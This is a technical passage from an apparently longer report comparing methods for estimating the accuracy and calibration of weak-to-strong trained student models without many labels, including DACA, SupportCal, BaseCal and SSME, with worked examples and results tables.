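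Dawid–Skene, a 1979 method that infers the accuracy of several labellers from their answers, can give poor estimates when errors are strongly correlated. It allows different error rates for each class but assumes that errors are independent given the class. In *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) tested it on nine classifiers that predicted whether emergency patients would be admitted to hospital. The classifiers were right about 74% of the time, and their outputs had an average correlation of 0.93. With 20 correct labels available, Dawid–Skene's accuracy estimates were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 7.3 points for the accuracy measured on those labels alone.

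On four other tasks, the method was off by only 4 to 5 points. The classifiers on those tasks were 88% to 98% accurate, so they made fewer errors that could overlap. A student that is 79% accurate is closer to the hospital case.

### Confidence from a model that was not sharpened

Language models usually go through pretraining on large amounts of text and then post-training, which turns them into assistants through example answers and human preferences. Post-training often makes them overconfident, while the pretrained versions tend to be better calibrated. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use this difference in a method called Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA):

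1. Give both versions the same unlabelled multiple-choice questions and record their probabilities for each option.
2. Keep the questions on which both versions prefer the same option.
3. Find the temperature that brings the post-trained version's probabilities on these questions closest to the pretrained version's, as measured by KL divergence.
4. Apply this temperature to the post-trained version on every question.

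DACA leaves out questions on which the two versions disagree because the pretrained version's confidence refers to its own answer. Suppose they disagree on 30% of questions, and on those the pretrained version is right 20% of the time and the post-trained version 60%. If the pretrained version is calibrated and the post-trained version matches its mean confidence over all questions, AC for the post-trained version is 0.3 × (60 − 20) = 12 percentage points too low.

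Disagreements also raise the temperature. When the two versions disagree on a question with two options, the pretrained version gives less than 0.5 to the post-trained version's answer. The best temperature for that question alone is infinite, which gives each option 0.5. Luo, Wang and colleagues state a similar result for more options, but *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact condition that allows exceptions. For example, the best temperature can be finite if both versions give the same third option a very low probability.

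The table gives the ECE that Luo, Wang and colleagues measured, in percentage points. MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and MedMCQA has questions from medical entrance exams.

| Model and questions | Uncorrected | DACA | Temperature scaling with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, MMLU | 23.68 | 8.60 | 9.75 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 16.38 | 8.39 | 8.66 |
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat, MMLU | 16.20 | 9.47 | 8.59 |
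| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, MMLU | 12.87 | 7.84 | 8.36 |
| GPT-4o, MedMCQA | 21.23 | 6.99 | – |

DACA did about as well as scaling with correct labels, though the labelled set for each MMLU subject was small. GPT-4o's pretrained version isn't public, so the reference was the much smaller pretrained Gemma-3-12B. AC's error can't exceed the ECE, so DACA would leave AC off by at most 7 to 9.5 points on average in these tests.

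In tests by Luo, Lin and colleagues, the median disagreement rate was 28.9% on MedMCQA and 46.7% on MathQA, a set of mathematics problems. DACA's mean ECE was 6.7 points on MedMCQA and 7.8 points on MathQA, but 16.6 points when the models classified the sentiment of tweets. The tweet task is closer to the classification tasks used in weak-to-strong experiments, although it has three classes.

Their own method, SupportCal, keeps the disagreements but gives each a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is high when the model's pretrained version and several other pretrained models all assign the post-trained version's answer nearly as high a probability as their own top answer. SupportCal reduced mean ECE to 5.1, 5.7 and 15.1 points on the three tasks. Disagreements therefore contain some useful information, but using it barely helped on the tweets.

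### Does this work when the student overrules its supervisor?

For a student trained with the auxiliary confidence loss, an obvious reference model for DACA is the same model trained on the same weak labels without the loss. Its confidence reflects how strongly the weak labels support each answer, so DACA could remove much of the confidence that the loss adds. But the two models disagree mainly where the student trained with the loss contradicts the weak labels. DACA would exclude those answers when fitting the temperature, then apply the same temperature to them.

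In the earlier example, a student overruled the weak labels on 40% of target examples. Weak-label support averaged 0.3 for those answers and 0.9 for the rest, so with α = 0.75 the student's confidence averaged 0.825 and 0.975, respectively. If every answer within a group has the same confidence, DACA needs a temperature of about 1.67 to lower 0.975 to the reference's 0.9. That temperature also lowers confidence in the answers that overruled the weak labels from 0.825 to 0.717, so AC falls from 91.5% to 82.7%.

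| Overrulings that are right | Other answers that are right | True accuracy | Error of AC before DACA | Error of AC after DACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | +1.5 points | −7.3 points |
| 50% | 100% | 80% | +11.5 points | +2.7 points |

DACA makes the estimate worse in the first case and better in the second, and the confidences don't reveal which case applies.

Another possible reference is the student before it saw any weak labels. Its confidence doesn't come from the supervisor, so it could also correct part of the gap between agreement and accuracy. This requires a pretrained model that can already do the task from a prompt and is calibrated on it. DACA ignores examples where the two models disagree when it fits the temperature, so it leaves out mistakes that the student learned from the weak labels and the pretrained model would not make. Suppose the student's confidence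 after this correction is 0.85 on every answer, and 85% of the answers it shares with the pretrained model are right. If weak training changed 20% of the answers and only half of the changed ones are right, accuracy is 78% and AC is 7 points too high.

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the pretrained model score the post-trained model's answer, so disagreements between the two don't have to be left out. The confidence is the average probability the pretrained model gives to the answer's words or word parts. On MMLU, this gave an ECE of 3.8 to 4.7 points for three models, compared with 4.7 to 7.0 for DACA. The confidence estimates were much less accurate on some questions with free-form answers, with an ECE of 23 to 32 points on Natural Questions.

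With two classes, this method gives a confidence below 0.5 to every answer that contradicts the pretrained model. For example, a student might change 20% of the pretrained model's answers, and the method might give the changed answers an average confidence of 0.3. If 80% of the changes are right, they alone make the accuracy estimate 10 points too low. If only 10% are right, they make it 4 points too high.

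### Predicting correctness from weaker models

A reference model can be less capable than the model it evaluates. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction*, report that smaller, weaker models can predict with high accuracy how likely a frontier model is to answer a question correctly. This is plausible if questions that are hard for weak models are often hard for strong ones too. A weaker reference model would help less when the student has learned to answer questions its supervisor finds hard, or when the supervisor makes mistakes on questions it finds easy.

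*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) also makes no assumption about which model is stronger. One model generates an answer, and another, the verifier, reads the question and answer. The signal is the verifier's perplexity on the answer, which is high when the verifier finds it unlikely:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each answer token).

When a classifier's answers are each one token (a word or part of a word), perplexity is 1 divided by the verifier's probability for the student's answer. A probability of 0.8 gives a perplexity of 1.25, and a probability of 0.2 gives 5.

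The supervisor would be a poor verifier for its own student because it would assign low perplexity to mistakes the student copied from it and high perplexity to the student's corrections. A model unconnected to the weak labels would be better. Perplexity only ranks the answers, so the developer would still need correct labels to turn it into an accuracy estimate, for instance by using it in place of confidence in ATC.

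### Combining trusted labels with agreement

Unlabelled examples might make the accuracy measured on a small random sample of trusted labels more precise. One simple method measures agreement on a very large unlabelled set, then uses the trusted sample to correct for the difference between agreement and accuracy:

estimate = agreement on unlabelled data + (accuracy − agreement on trusted sample).

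This estimate is unbiased even if the student copies most of its supervisor's mistakes. But in a two-class task, it is less precise than an estimate from the trusted sample alone whenever the student is more accurate than its supervisor and the supervisor is right at least half the time.

The proof compares the variance from one trusted example under each method, which is s(1 − s) for accuracy alone and (1 − a) − (s − A)² for the corrected estimate. The bias identity implies that s and A differ by at most 1 − a, so the corrected estimate's variance is at least a(1 − a). This bound is larger than s(1 − s) when s is greater than a and a is at least one half.

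The student that is right 79% of the time agrees with its 70% accurate supervisor on 84% of inputs. With 100 trusted labels, estimating its accuracy from the labels alone gives a standard error of 4.1 points, while the corrected estimate has a standard error of 5.5 points. Giving agreement a smaller weight avoids this increase but offers almost no improvement over the labels alone, because agreement is a very weak predictor of whether this student's answers are right. The student is right about 79% of the time when it agrees with the supervisor and 78% of the time when it disagrees.

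### Semi-supervised model evaluation

Confidence scores may separate right answers from wrong ones better than agreement does. In *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration*, Welinder, Welling and Perona (2012) used a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones to fit one standard probability distribution to a classifier's scores for each true class. They accurately estimated some classifiers' performance with only 10 or 20 labels, but the estimates were biased when the scores didn't fit the chosen distributions.

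Shanmugam and colleagues extend this approach to several classifiers at once and use more flexible distributions. Their method is called semi-supervised model evaluation (SSME):

1. Convert each classifier's probabilities into scores without limits at 0 and 1. With two classes, the score is the logarithm of the odds.
2. Give each unlabelled example a provisional class, drawn at random using the classifiers' average probabilities.
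3. For each class, estimate how common each combination of the classifiers' scores is.
4. Use the result to recalculate the class probabilities of each unlabelled example. Labelled examples keep their correct labels. Repeat this and the previous step 1,000 times.
5. Draw labels from the final probabilities, compute each classifier's accuracy with them and the correct labels, and average over many draws.

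Suppose the classes are equally common and an example's combination of scores is three times as common in class 1 as in class 0. The example then has a 75% chance of belonging to class 1, so a student that predicts class 1 gets an expected credit of 0.75. This works like AC, but uses a probability inferred from all the classifiers' scores instead of the student's own confidence.

Shanmugam and colleagues tested SSME on five two-class tasks, three with hospital records, one with molecules and one with toxic comments. Each test used 1,000 unlabelled examples. The table gives the mean absolute error of the accuracy estimates in percentage points, averaged here over the five tasks. AutoEval, an existing method, uses labelled examples to correct accuracy estimates made from a classifier's own predictions. Bayesian calibration recalibrates each classifier's probabilities on the labelled examples.

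| Method | 20 labels | 50 labels | 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 5.9 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| AutoEval | 5.3 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Bayesian calibration | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| SSME, one classifier at a time | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| SSME, all classifiers together | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

SSME with 20 labels gave more accurate estimates than 100 labels alone. Most of this advantage came from using several classifiers. With one classifier at a time, SSME did no better than Bayesian calibration once there were 50 labels. On the toxic comments, the task closest to the weak-to-strong language experiments, one-classifier SSME had an error of 6.7 points with 20 labels, slightly worse than the 6.0 points for labels alone. With all seven classifiers, its error was 2.3 points.

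More labels hardly improved the full version of SSME, which suggests that its remaining errors came more from the fitted distributions than from a lack of labels. On the molecule task with 100 labels, SSME was off by 2.4 points, while an estimate from the labels alone was off by 2.0. A developer with several hundred trusted labels might do better without SSME.

Shanmugam and colleagues found that the method of Welinder and colleagues was off by an average of 12.9 points with 20 labels. They used only one family of distributions, whereas Welinder and colleagues recommend trying several. Even so, the result suggests that it is risky to assume a simple shape for the scores of a sharpened student, many of which may lie close to the extremes.

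SSME doesn't assume that classifiers make independent errors. On the hospital-admission task, where Dawid–Skene was off by 19.6 points, SSME was off by 1.9. But those classifiers had learned from correct labels and were well calibrated, with an ECE of 4 points or less, so their average probabilities gave SSME a good starting point.

Students trained on the same weak labels would be a harder test. If they all copy the supervisor's mistakes as confidently as they give correct answers, their scores contain no information about which answers are wrong, and the unlabelled examples add nothing to the trusted sample. SSME might also recover the supervisor's classes instead of the true ones, because the students' scores would separate the supervisor's classes more clearly. Including models not trained on the weak labels could help, since their scores may differ on the copied mistakes.

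SSME also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution. This assumption would fail if only easy examples had trusted labels, and Shanmugam and colleagues leave such distribution shifts to future work.

### What each correction needs

| Correction | What it needs | Bias it can remove | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling on weak labels | New labels from the supervisor | Overconfidence about agreement with the supervisor | Agreement differs from accuracy |
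| Undoing the auxiliary loss | The value of α and a student that has fully fitted the loss | Confidence added by the loss | Training stops early, or weak-label support differs from accuracy |
| Temperature scaling on trusted labels | Correct labels from the target distribution | Average overconfidence on that distribution | The target data changes, or the labels cover only easy examples |
| Known supervisor accuracy | The supervisor's accuracy, agreement, and independent errors with equal rates in both classes | The gap between agreement and accuracy | The student copies mistakes, or errors are more common in one class |
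| DACA | A calibrated reference model and unlabelled examples | Overconfidence on answers shared with the reference | Accuracy is different where the student and reference disagree |
| Agreement corrected with trusted labels | A random trusted sample and the supervisor's labels | The gap between agreement and accuracy | Never biased, but less precise than the trusted sample if the student beats its supervisor |
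| SSME | A small random trusted sample, many unlabelled examples and preferably several classifiers | Both parts of AC's bias | The classifiers share confident mistakes, or the labelled and unlabelled data differ |
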